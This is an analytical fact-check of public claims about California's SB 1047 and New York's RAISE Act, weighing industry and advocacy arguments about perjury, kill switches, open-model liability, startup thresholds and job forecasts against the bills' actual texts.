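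These arguments are better than Y Combinator's, but they don't show that its claim was right. The definition of willfulness a16z offered still includes knowledge of the facts. The firm's "regardless of likelihood" is also hard to reconcile with the bill, which referred only to harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", words a16z quotes earlier in the same section of its letter. And the vagueness of the certification would often have protected the person signing it, because the more a sworn statement depends on judgement, the harder it is to prove that the signer knew it was false.

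The remaining worry is about investigations. If an engineer writes a memo about a remote danger, the chief technology officer reads it but leaves the danger out of the certification, and the harm then occurs, a prosecutor would have evidence that the officer knew about the risk. It is doubtful that a jury would convict, but few executives would want to risk a trial. Brookings notes that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision, but adds that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer still, because intent is so hard to prove.

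A16z also predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications long and uninformative. It cited research on financial reporting that found that, beyond a certain point, additional disclosures were associated with worse decisions by analysts. Some evidence therefore supports the forecast, and it was a reasonable argument for removing the perjury penalty, which the legislature did in August.

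Y Combinator's claim that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" was false, because perjury requires a lie. The word "could" doesn't make the claim true just because almost anyone could face a mistaken prosecution. In its letter, a16z defends only the broader claim that the bill would create criminal liability in some cases, which was true.

### The shutdown duty

Developers can't switch off copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. A law that required them to be able to shut down every copy would therefore ban open release in practice. The question is whether SB 1047 had such a requirement.

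Y Combinator warned in its letter that the kill switch and the bill's safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Fei-Fei Li wrote in a later op-ed for Fortune, "This kill switch will devastate the open-source community." Lovely pointed out that a16z had recently invested in Li's AI company and that the op-ed didn't mention it. The undisclosed investment is a reason to read the op-ed with care, but it doesn't show that a16z had any part in it.

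The bill's definition of "full shutdown" changed repeatedly in 2024:

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on computers in the possession or control of "a person" | Included, if read literally |
| 5 June | The same, but only on computers of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard licences | Excluded, in awkward wording |
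| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
| Final, August | Training, and covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded |

The May wording was bad for open models. The bill defined "a person" as any individual, company or other non-governmental group, which would include everyone who had downloaded an open model. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance asked how a shutdown switch could work once a third party had the model and complained that "the bill does not answer that question", which was a fair criticism of the early version it was reading.

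Wiener later said that the bill had "never required" developers to keep shutdown powers over derivative models outside their control. Brookings likewise wrote that earlier versions had unambiguously made the duty depend on developer control. The May definition doesn't support either claim. Wiener may well have intended a narrow duty from the start, but the wording was broader.

The 5 June amendment mostly fixed the problem. It replaced "a person" with the original developer and operators of computing clusters. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, it also exempted models under a licence that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis". This is a roundabout description of an open licence, which anyone can accept without asking permission. The Chamber of Commerce reasonably called the exclusions needlessly hard to interpret.

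Two weeks later the Assembly committee tried to simplify the definition and made it less clear. The new version dropped the licence exception. It required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", with no mention of control, and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the duty applied only to models that developers controlled, but the text didn't quite limit the duty to those models.

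Brookings called the claim about open models ambiguous because the bill could be read two ways on downloaded copies. A downloaded copy could count as a derivative, since the bill defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, and the developer would then have no duty to be able to shut it down. It could also count as "a covered model", and the duty would then apply wherever the copy was. A16z took the second view in its August letter and cited the definition in support.

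The first reading is probably better, because if "a covered model" already included every downloaded copy, there would have been little point in limiting unmodified copies to those the developer controlled. But a company deciding whether to give away a model that had cost $100 million to train would want more certainty about what the provision meant.

Y Combinator's warning was therefore debatable when it appeared, and "could" made it more careful than Li's "will devastate," which presented one reading of a disputed clause as a certainty. Neither statement should be called simply "false," as Lovely called Li's.

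A16z made two further objections to the shutdown duty, and both are weaker. It argued that every developer would need a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But the bill's test was whether training would take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and companies generally know in advance whether they will spend that much. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. The committee had partly addressed this by letting developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs the model, since a company can switch off its own servers without a backdoor in the model.

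### Liability for what other people do with a model

The shutdown problem could be fixed with a few words, but it was much harder to answer the worry that a company releasing an open model would be legally responsible for what strangers did with it.

The June amendments limited some duties to derivatives that the developer controlled. These duties included shutdown, protection against theft and reporting of safety incidents. Two important duties had no such limit. Developers had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or enable such harm. A copy modified by an outsider counted as a derivative unless the modification used a very large amount of computing power.

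Safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip them from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that nobody knew how to ensure that a model can't be adapted to harmful uses, and that there was no known defence against people who retrain an open model to undo its safety training.

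The Assembly committee supported the bill but had its own doubts about this part. Under the June amendments, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until the person modifying it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model covered. Much smaller changes can alter how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that GPT-4 had learned from about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about 65 million times less text. The committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety across that range, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its amendments let a new state regulator adjust the threshold from 2027 but did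 not otherwise address the problem.

Opponents often overstated developers' liability under the bill. Midha claimed that it made developers responsible for "any misuse of their models" and compared it to blaming carmakers for every accident involving a modified car. This was false, because the bill required reasonable safeguards against mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and comparably grave harms. A scam run on a modified model would not have been covered. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) also overstated the bill's effect by arguing that its criminal and civil liability was "incompatible" with open-source software. The criminal liability was for perjury, which developers of open models could avoid as easily as developers of closed ones by telling the truth.

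Wiener replied that anyone harmed could already sue a developer of any size under ordinary tort law if its model contributed to the harm. He argued that SB 1047 was much narrower because only the attorney general could sue under it, and "if and only if" a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

That last part was wrong. Wiener's letter, which accused his opponents of inaccuracy, described the bill as milder than it was. Under the June text, a court could order a developer to delete a model only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. But the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill didn't make those penalties conditional on a catastrophe until August.

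A16z's August letter also disputed his account of existing law. The firm argued that software companies usually have contracts with their users, and that courts often won't allow negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract covers. This argument has some force when a business customer loses money, but very little for the disasters that SB 1047 was about, since someone injured in an attack on a water system has no contract with the company whose model the attacker used. The firm had a stronger point about the penalties and deletion orders, which were new.

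Supporters also emphasised how much would have to go wrong before a developer owed damages. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* listed conditions that all had to hold, including that the model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe and that its training exceeded the bill's thresholds. The developer would also escape liability if the attacker could have done just as well with a search engine, a weaker model or public information. These conditions rule out most imaginable cases, but they don't help much with the one that worried open developers, in which somebody removes a powerful model's safeguards and uses it for something no weaker tool could have done.

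Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if juries decided that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. But it said the bill would add this obstacle only to the extent that tort law didn't already impose a similar standard. Courts had not settled how tort law applied to open models, so both sides were partly guessing about what the bill would add.

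The effect would also have taken time to appear. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations, but it expected open models to grow and said the bill "seems intended to freeze" them at their 2024 level. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-model platform Hugging Face, said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might train covered models, as well as large companies. Jernite sympathised with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable but thought it was based on a misunderstanding of how the field works.

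"Open source AI research in the U.S. will be completely crushed," Midha predicted, because of the legal risks. But a16z offered little evidence for such a sweeping forecast. A more modest prediction, that some companies would keep their most capable models closed, was plausible, and many supporters would have accepted that result. They thought a developer shouldn't publish a model that could help a stranger kill hundreds of people if nobody could stop the stranger from removing its safeguards. Opponents doubted that models posed such dangers or thought the benefits of open models outweighed them, and the bill's text can't settle that disagreement.

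### The same objection to the RAISE Act

The AI Alliance raised the liability worry again in 2025, after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. In *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses*, it argued that the act would impose "steep liability" on large developers of open models "if others use or modify their models to cause hypothetical harm", which would push them to stop releasing such models. It based its objection to open-model rules on liability and the cost of compliance, and didn't repeat the arguments about perjury or a kill switch.

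The bill did allow penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the Alliance's description makes it sound as though a developer would owe money whenever somebody else did harm with its model. Under the version passed in June 2025, a developer would have owed penalties only for its own violations, such as releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Alliance's headline claim is therefore misleading, although it does mention the "unreasonable risk" standard and gives the thresholds for critical harm in a footnote, so a patient reader could work out what the bill penalized.

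"Open source developers cannot possibly foresee and prevent every potential misuse of their models," the Alliance also wrote. This is true, but the act did not require them to, just as SB 1047 had not required developers to prove misuse impossible. The Alliance again overstated the act's requirements when it discussed distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It warned that open developers would have to assess the risks of "any smaller model" made from theirs, but according to the Alliance's own footnote, the act's definition of a frontier model included a distilled model only if its computing costs were above $5 million.

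Its complaint that "unreasonable risk" is a subjective standard was fairer. The RAISE Act's release rule used the same wording for open and closed developers, but it would have been riskier for open ones. They can't monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after discovering a danger, so they have to judge the risk correctly before release, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a mistake later.

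## The claim that the bills regulate startups

The campaigns' most common claim was that the bills would regulate startups. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made it about SB 1047, and the American Innovators Network and the AI Alliance made it about the RAISE Act. Supporters answered that startups were exempt. To some extent, the two sides were talking about different companies. A "startup" can be four people building an app on somebody else's model, or a two-year-old company that has raised a billion dollars to train its own. Both bills set thresholds for computing power and its cost, and neither exempted companies for being young or small. The four people building an app would never come near those thresholds, but the billion-dollar company might cross them.

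(The claim would have been easier to defend against AB 1064, which covered companion chatbots regardless of model size.)

### Who counted as a developer under SB 1047

When a16z wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener on 2 August 2024, the current version of his bill was the one dated 3 July. A model could become a "covered model" in two ways:

- Somebody trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.
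- Somebody made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.)

Under the first route, a company had to meet both the computing and the spending thresholds, so the bill did not cover a company that reached 10^26 operations for $60 million. The second route had no spending threshold.

The safety duties fell on the "developer", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined in June as the person who did the initial training of a covered model, by either route. Anyone who changed a covered model too little to count as a developer had made a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible for it. *California Dreamin'* (2024), a guide to the July version by the law firm Foley & Lardner, includes copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25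 operations among the derivatives.

In August the legislature added a dollar figure to the second route. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the fine-tuning had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less was not a developer and had no obligations, and that no agency could change the figure. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the final definition of "developer" supports his account.

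The bill could have regulated startups in one other way, through separate duties on anyone operating a very large computing cluster. These included checking the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill did not exempt small cloud providers, but a cluster met the definition only if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Few startups own a cluster that large.

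### "Regardless of training costs"

Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm called this incorrect in its August letter, saying that the bill "applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs".

The firm's criticism of the July version was fair. The Assembly committee had made the same mistake as Wiener when it wrote that the bill's requirements only affected models costing over $100 million, although its own summary of the bill included the fine-tuning rule, which had no dollar figure. Fine-tuning with enough operations to fall under that rule was still expensive in 2024. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the same fine-tuning might one day have cost $3 million, which many startups could afford. The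 $10 million floor resolved the problem two weeks later.

The letter also claimed that because derivatives had no minimum threshold for computing power or cost, "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it" in any way would be subject to the law. It was right about the threshold, since even an unmodified copy was a derivative, but its conclusion is false because making a derivative didn't by itself make anyone a developer. A startup could have downloaded a covered model, connected it to a search engine and fine-tuned it on its customers' questions without taking on any of the developer's duties, as long as the fine-tuning stayed below 3 × 10^25 operations.

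### Startups that raise more than $100 million

A16z also argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above it. As evidence, the firm wrote that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

Some startups do raise this much, which is a good argument against the claim that no startup could ever have been covered. But the bill counted the cost of the computing power for one model, not the money a company raises. A company that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff, buy data, run experiments that fail and serve its customers, and it may train several models. A16z's own description of training costs included data, which the bill didn't count.

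The firm's footnotes make "routinely" very hard to defend. They list three models that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. If public data showed only three models above that level, early-stage startups were not routinely training models above 10^26. In June, the Assembly committee had described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

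A16z had also applied the wrong threshold to those three models. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained theirs from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26. In its letter, A16z used the three models as the baseline for predicting that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year".

a16z also predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, calling this a "virtual certainty" given Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The firm cited US export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. This is a good argument against a threshold based only on the number of operations, but not against one that also requires spending $100 million, because cheaper computing makes the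 dollar threshold harder to reach. If the price of computing halves, a model that used to cost $120 million will cost $60 million, and the bill will no longer cover it.

The export-control comparison does fit the July fine-tuning rule, which had only an operations threshold. It also fits a related complaint that a new state agency could rewrite the definitions from 2027. The agency could have changed the number of operations for training or fine-tuning, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. Until August, then, that figure protected startups that trained their own models from a lower operations threshold, but startups that fine-tuned covered models could rely only on the agency's judgement.

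### The RAISE Act's two-part test

New York's bill imposed duties on any "large developer". The version both houses passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined this as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt when doing academic research.

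Both conditions depend on two definitions. "Compute cost" meant the price of the computing power used in a model's *final training run*, at average US cloud prices. A "frontier model" was either of the following:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million
- a model distilled from one of those, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

The bill counted distillation only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a narrow model trained on a large model's answers to sort invoices would probably not have qualified.

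The second condition, the running total, matters only for a company whose frontier models are all distilled from other models. A company that trains any other kind of frontier model already meets it, because that model alone cost more than $100 million.

### "Every startup will eventually be covered"

The American Innovators Network's page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* listed "myths" and "facts" about the bill. It asked readers to tell Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, so its claims should be checked against the version passed in June. One "myth" was that the threshold limited the bill to major developers. The network replied that the $100 million was "calculated over the entire life of a company" and would "include all of the research a company devotes to building it". It concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered."

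The part about the life of a company is nearly right. The bill set no time limit on the spending total, so money spent in 2025 would still have counted in 2040. It also didn't adjust the $100 million threshold for inflation, unlike SB 1047, which would have done so from 2026.

The part about research is false. Compute cost left out salaries, data, office rent and every training run except the last. A company that spent $80 million on failed runs and $90 million on the final one would have spent $170 million on computing power without producing a frontier model as the bill defined it.

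An earlier version that the New York State Senate published explains only part of this. Its definition of compute cost covered the computing power used "in training a model" and did not mention the final run, so an opponent could have argued that abandoned runs counted too. But that version also included only computing power and required more than $100 million in total.

The claim about "every startup" is false even on a generous reading, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the total. A startup that builds a travel-booking app on a rented model spends nothing on training frontier models, so its total would stay at zero however many years it operated. A startup that trains its own small models would also add nothing to the total unless one of them met the definition of a frontier model.

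The network added that "more efficient" training would make it easy for startups to reach the threshold. This repeats a16z's mistake about Moore's law, because more efficient training costs less and so doesn't make the threshold easier to reach. Its warning that the bill "applies to distilled models that cost just $5 million" was more accurate. The bill did count such models as frontier models, and the low figure surprises people. But the network left out that the company making them also had to meet the $100 million test.

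An earlier campaign page, the American Innovators Network's *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down". The page criticised the RAISE Act together with two other bills, so it is hard to tell which bill the warning was about. If it was about the RAISE Act, the forecast relies on a false assumption, because the bill would have required nothing of a startup until it had spent more than $100 million.

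### The $5 million claim

The AI Alliance gave a more specific number, writing that the act would regulate any developer whose compute costs for a frontier model, or a model distilled from one, exceeded $5 million.

This is false too. The bill put duties only on large developers, and a company didn't become one by spending $5 million on a distilled model, even though that made the model a frontier model. The first half of the sentence doesn't match the bill either, because a model that wasn't distilled had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model. The Alliance gave the bill's definition of a frontier model in a footnote but left out its definition of a large developer. Elsewhere on the same page, it contradicted its own claim by complaining that the bill limited its scope "only to 'large' developers" and left out smaller ones "regardless of any risks their models may pose".

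The mistake may have come from the earlier version of the bill, which defined a large developer as someone who had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million *and* had spent more than $100 million in total. Without the second condition, the definition is close to the Alliance's sentence.

Similar misreadings appeared outside the campaigns. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, suggested that requiring records of tests "may push smaller startups and research organizations out of the market". The requirement applied only to large developers. It might have discouraged a company from becoming one, but it couldn't have driven out a small startup that had never trained a frontier model.

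On the other side, Encode wrote that "small startups are completely exempt". This was right in practice for any company that most people would call a small startup, but "completely" was slightly too strong because of an odd clause about sales. If "a person" transferred all the rights in a frontier model to somebody else, the buyer would be "considered the large developer". Under a literal reading, a small company that bought a $6 million distilled model outright could have taken on the duties even though the seller never had them. A court would more likely have read the clause as passing on a large developer's existing duties, and none of the campaigns seems to have raised it.

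### The law as finally amended

Hochul signed the promised amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the compute-cost thresholds with a test of annual revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer has the distillation clause and defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

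Most of the duties apply only to companies in the upper tier. A company in the lower tier must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers.

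The old warning about thresholds based on operations still applies in one place, the lower tier, which has no cost threshold. If 10^26 operations one day cost $20 million, a startup that spends that much on a model will have light duties under the amended law that it would not have had under the version the campaigns attacked. Gluck noticed the same feature in California's SB 53, which can require transparency reports from "even smaller firms" if they train a frontier model, but concluded that neither that law nor the June version of the RAISE Act was aimed at small developers.

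Startups that fine-tune other companies' models are better protected, because the definition of "frontier developer" depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A startup that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and adds a small amount of fine-tuning has not used 10^26 operations itself, even though the amended law counts both the original training and later modifications when measuring a model's computing power.

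### One company under each text

Suppose a New York company distils a small model from a frontier model and spends $6 million on the final training run. The small model is about as capable as the frontier model, and the company has never trained another model.

| Text | Who had duties as a developer | The company with one $6 million distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Not covered |
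| SB 1047, final text | The same, but the fine-tuning also had to cost over $10 million | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on final runs of frontier models | Not covered until its 17th such model |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Not covered |

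SB 1047 had no rule about distillation. A distilled model is a new, smaller model, not a modified copy, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training reached 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

The result could have been different if the company had spent its $6 million fine-tuning a covered model. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $6 million buys 6 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. If computing became five times cheaper, the same $6 million would reach that threshold, and the company would be a developer under the July version. It would not be one under the final version, which also set a $10 million threshold for the cost of fine-tuning.

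Under the RAISE Act as passed, the company met the first condition when it finished its model, which had cost more than $5 million. It was still $94 million short of the $100 million total in the second condition. Sixteen such models would have brought its total to $96 million, and a seventeenth to $102 million. If the company had distilled a new one every three months, it would have become a large developer after a little over four years. The American Innovators Network's warning about lifetime totals was correct for this unusual kind of company. If each model had cost $4.9 million, none would have counted, however many the company made.

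The amended law would cover the company only if the company itself used more than 10^26 operations on a model. Computing would have to become about 17 times cheaper before $6 million could buy that much, and even then the company would be in the lower tier unless its revenue had passed $500 million.

### Startups that depend on other companies' models

A law can hurt startups it doesn't regulate if large developers respond by withholding the models those startups build on. The AI Alliance made this argument alongside its mistaken one about $5 million, and this one fits New York much better. According to figures the Alliance cites, 71 percent of the state's AI startups work on applications, compared with 66 percent worldwide. Those companies are far more likely to use a frontier model than to train one.

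The argument is a forecast that depends on three conditions. Large developers must decide that the legal risk outweighs the benefit of releasing a model, they must withhold it from New York or stop releasing open models altogether, and the startups must have no good substitute. A16z had some evidence for the first two. In its letter about SB 1047, it pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently announced that they would keep some AI models out of the European Union.

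The European case shows that companies sometimes withhold products from a large market. It doesn't show how they would have responded to the RAISE Act, which prohibited a release only if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that sells access to its model online would have had to give up its New York customers to avoid publishing a safety protocol and reporting incidents. Withholding was more plausible for open models, since their developers can't correct a mistake after release. The amended law dropped the prohibition, which removed much of the reason to hold a model back.

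Encode predicted the opposite, that startups would benefit from "more confidence" in the safety of the models they build on. That is plausible for a company selling to cautious customers such as hospitals and banks, but Encode offered no more evidence for its prediction than the Alliance did for its own.

A16z also worried that startups relying on a covered model "may suddenly lose access" if California's attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. The July text allowed a shutdown order, like a deletion order, only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The August amendments removed the explicit references to both kinds of order, though a court could still have issued an injunction.

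A less famous part of SB 1047 might have affected startups sooner. Before August, the bill would have required developers that sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices. Cluster operators could give discounts to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers, but startups weren't on the list, so a startup that had negotiated a discount on computing power could have lost it. Calvin wrote that startups and larger companies had both complained about unintended consequences, and the legislature removed the rule.

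### Jack Clark and "smaller companies"

Anthropic usually favours AI safety rules, but its co-founder Jack Clark also criticised the RAISE Act. In June 2025 he wrote on X that the bill could present a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Anthropic had taken no official position. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, replied that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies.

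Clark was worried about fines of millions of dollars for minor, technical violations. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at $10 million, with the amount "determined based on severity of the violation". A court would have been unlikely to impose the maximum for a late form, though the bill set no lower maximum for paperwork offences.

Clark's concern was reasonable if "smaller" meant companies smaller than Google but big enough to train a frontier model. For a company that had just passed the threshold, $10 million was almost a tenth of everything it had spent on final training runs, while for Google it would have been trivial. But many readers probably took "smaller" to mean ordinary startups, which left them with the same false impression as the American Innovators Network's page. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other main sponsor, overstated the opposite case when he told TechCrunch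 that the act would not limit technology companies' innovation in any way.

Clark's worry has a serious economic argument behind it. Some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose a safety protocol and the staff to maintain it cost $2 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $100 million budget and 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one. A16z argued along these lines that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire outside counsel. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar concern, that compliance might burden smaller open-source developers more than big closed ones. It lists this among objections that aren't exactly wrong but "tip easily into fully general objections". Almost any regulation costs a small company proportionally more. That is a reason to set the threshold high, and opponents using the argument had to show that $100 million was too low.

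Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue in order to protect startups. Lawfare notes that Amodei has cited both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that spare smaller companies. In August 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these rules, but the texts of both laws support Amodei's narrower claim about the exemptions.

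Well-funded startups face lighter regulation under the revenue test than they would have under the compute-cost test. Under the RAISE Act as passed, a young company that spends $300 million training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year would have had the same duties as Google and faced the same maximum fines. Under the amended law, it has only the lower tier's duties, and the attorney general can't seek the act's civil penalties from it. Nobody yet knows what complying with either tier will cost. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large frontier developers to register with the state, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

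## Forecasts of lost jobs, departing companies and a patchwork of state laws

A forecast can mislead people even if nobody can yet prove it false. Imagine a city wants its four largest hotels to install sprinklers, and the hotels pay for an ad warning that the rule will "slow down the tourist industry that supports 60,000 jobs". Nobody can refute this until the sprinklers are in, and the figure of 60,000 may be accurate. But it includes every waiter, taxi driver and museum guard in the city, and many people who see the ad will take it as a rough estimate of how many jobs the sprinklers endanger.

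Several of the forecasts about AI bills are easier to judge if we know how many companies or workers each bill would have affected, and what would have had to happen for the predicted harm to follow.

### The AI Alliance's ads against the RAISE Act

On 23 November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance started running ads on Meta's platforms with the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, quotes the ads. The Alliance warned that the act would hold back major investments and a state "technology ecosystem powering 400,000 high-tech jobs". It called instead for AI development that is "open, trustworthy, and strengthens the Empire State."

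Field estimated from the ranges in Meta's ad library that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month and that the ads may have reached more than two million people, which works out to about a cent per person.

The Alliance's corporate members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Uber and Hugging Face. Its members also include many universities, such as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Penn and Yale. Field asked these institutions whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern replied, and it offered no comment before publication. The universities belonged to the group that paid for the ads, but no published evidence shows that any of them approved the campaign or contributed money to it. The Verge's headline, which said that universities "were part of the push" against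 the bill, therefore goes further than the evidence.

### Whose 400,000 jobs?

On its campaign page, the AI Alliance wrote that 400,000 New Yorkers work "in high-tech positions", the third-highest number of any state. In a footnote, it credited the figure to the technology and electronics page of Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency. The figure includes all high-tech jobs, not just those in AI.

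Such counts can be very broad. Koczak, a researcher at New York's Department of Labor, compared three of them in 2023. The state comptroller's count of 321,280 high-tech jobs in 2021, which also put New York third, included people who make communication equipment, maintain computer systems or work in biotechnology. Another report found about 369,000 jobs in New York City's "tech ecosystem" alone, including human resources managers at technology companies and programmers at banks.

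On the same page, the Alliance gave a more relevant figure of "over 40,000 AI or AI-adjacent jobs" in New York City. Tech:NYC's *NY Tech Ecosystem Snapshot* gives a similar figure for AI professionals. If every AI job in the city had disappeared, the state would still have had about nine-tenths of the jobs cited in the ad. The act would have regulated the employers of far fewer than 40,000 people, since most AI companies in New York never train a frontier model.

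The ad was misleading, even though it predicted slower growth and not the loss of 400,000 jobs. The Alliance wrote "will" rather than "could", gave no estimate of how many jobs would be affected, and put the 400,000 total for an entire sector where readers would expect that estimate. Growth could slow if startups lost the open models they build on, so an ad saying that the act could slow hiring at those startups would have been a defensible forecast.

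The American Innovators Network went further, writing at the top of its page against the bill that "hundreds of thousands of New York jobs are at risk." It gave no source. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, which is half the high-tech jobs in the state and about five times the number of AI jobs in New York City. The network didn't explain how a law about safety protocols at a handful of companies could endanger so many jobs. "At risk" is too vague for any future event to fully disprove, but the claim gives a false impression of how many employers the bill covered.

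The network claimed in a bullet point at the top of the page that the bill would drive businesses out of New York. Further down, it hedged, writing that the bill "could" push talent out of the state.

### "Far more onerous than any established framework globally"

The AI Alliance also wrote that New York would be the first state to impose a framework for frontier AI "far more onerous than any established framework globally". That judgment is partly a matter of opinion, but anyone can compare the duties and fines with those in other frameworks.

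The best comparison abroad is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the RAISE Act's threshold, and it sets no minimum training cost. Developers of such models must test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

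| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, plus cost thresholds | 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Ban on release | Yes, if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No identical rule, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
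| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The RAISE Act as passed was tougher than California's law. Its maximum fines were 10 to 30 times higher, and it could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

The comparison with Europe is much worse for the Alliance. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $300 million, 10 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. New York's maximum for repeat violations would be the higher one only for companies with turnover below about $1 billion. The EU rules also apply to more models. (The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, but the penalties were already in the Act when the Alliance was campaigning.)

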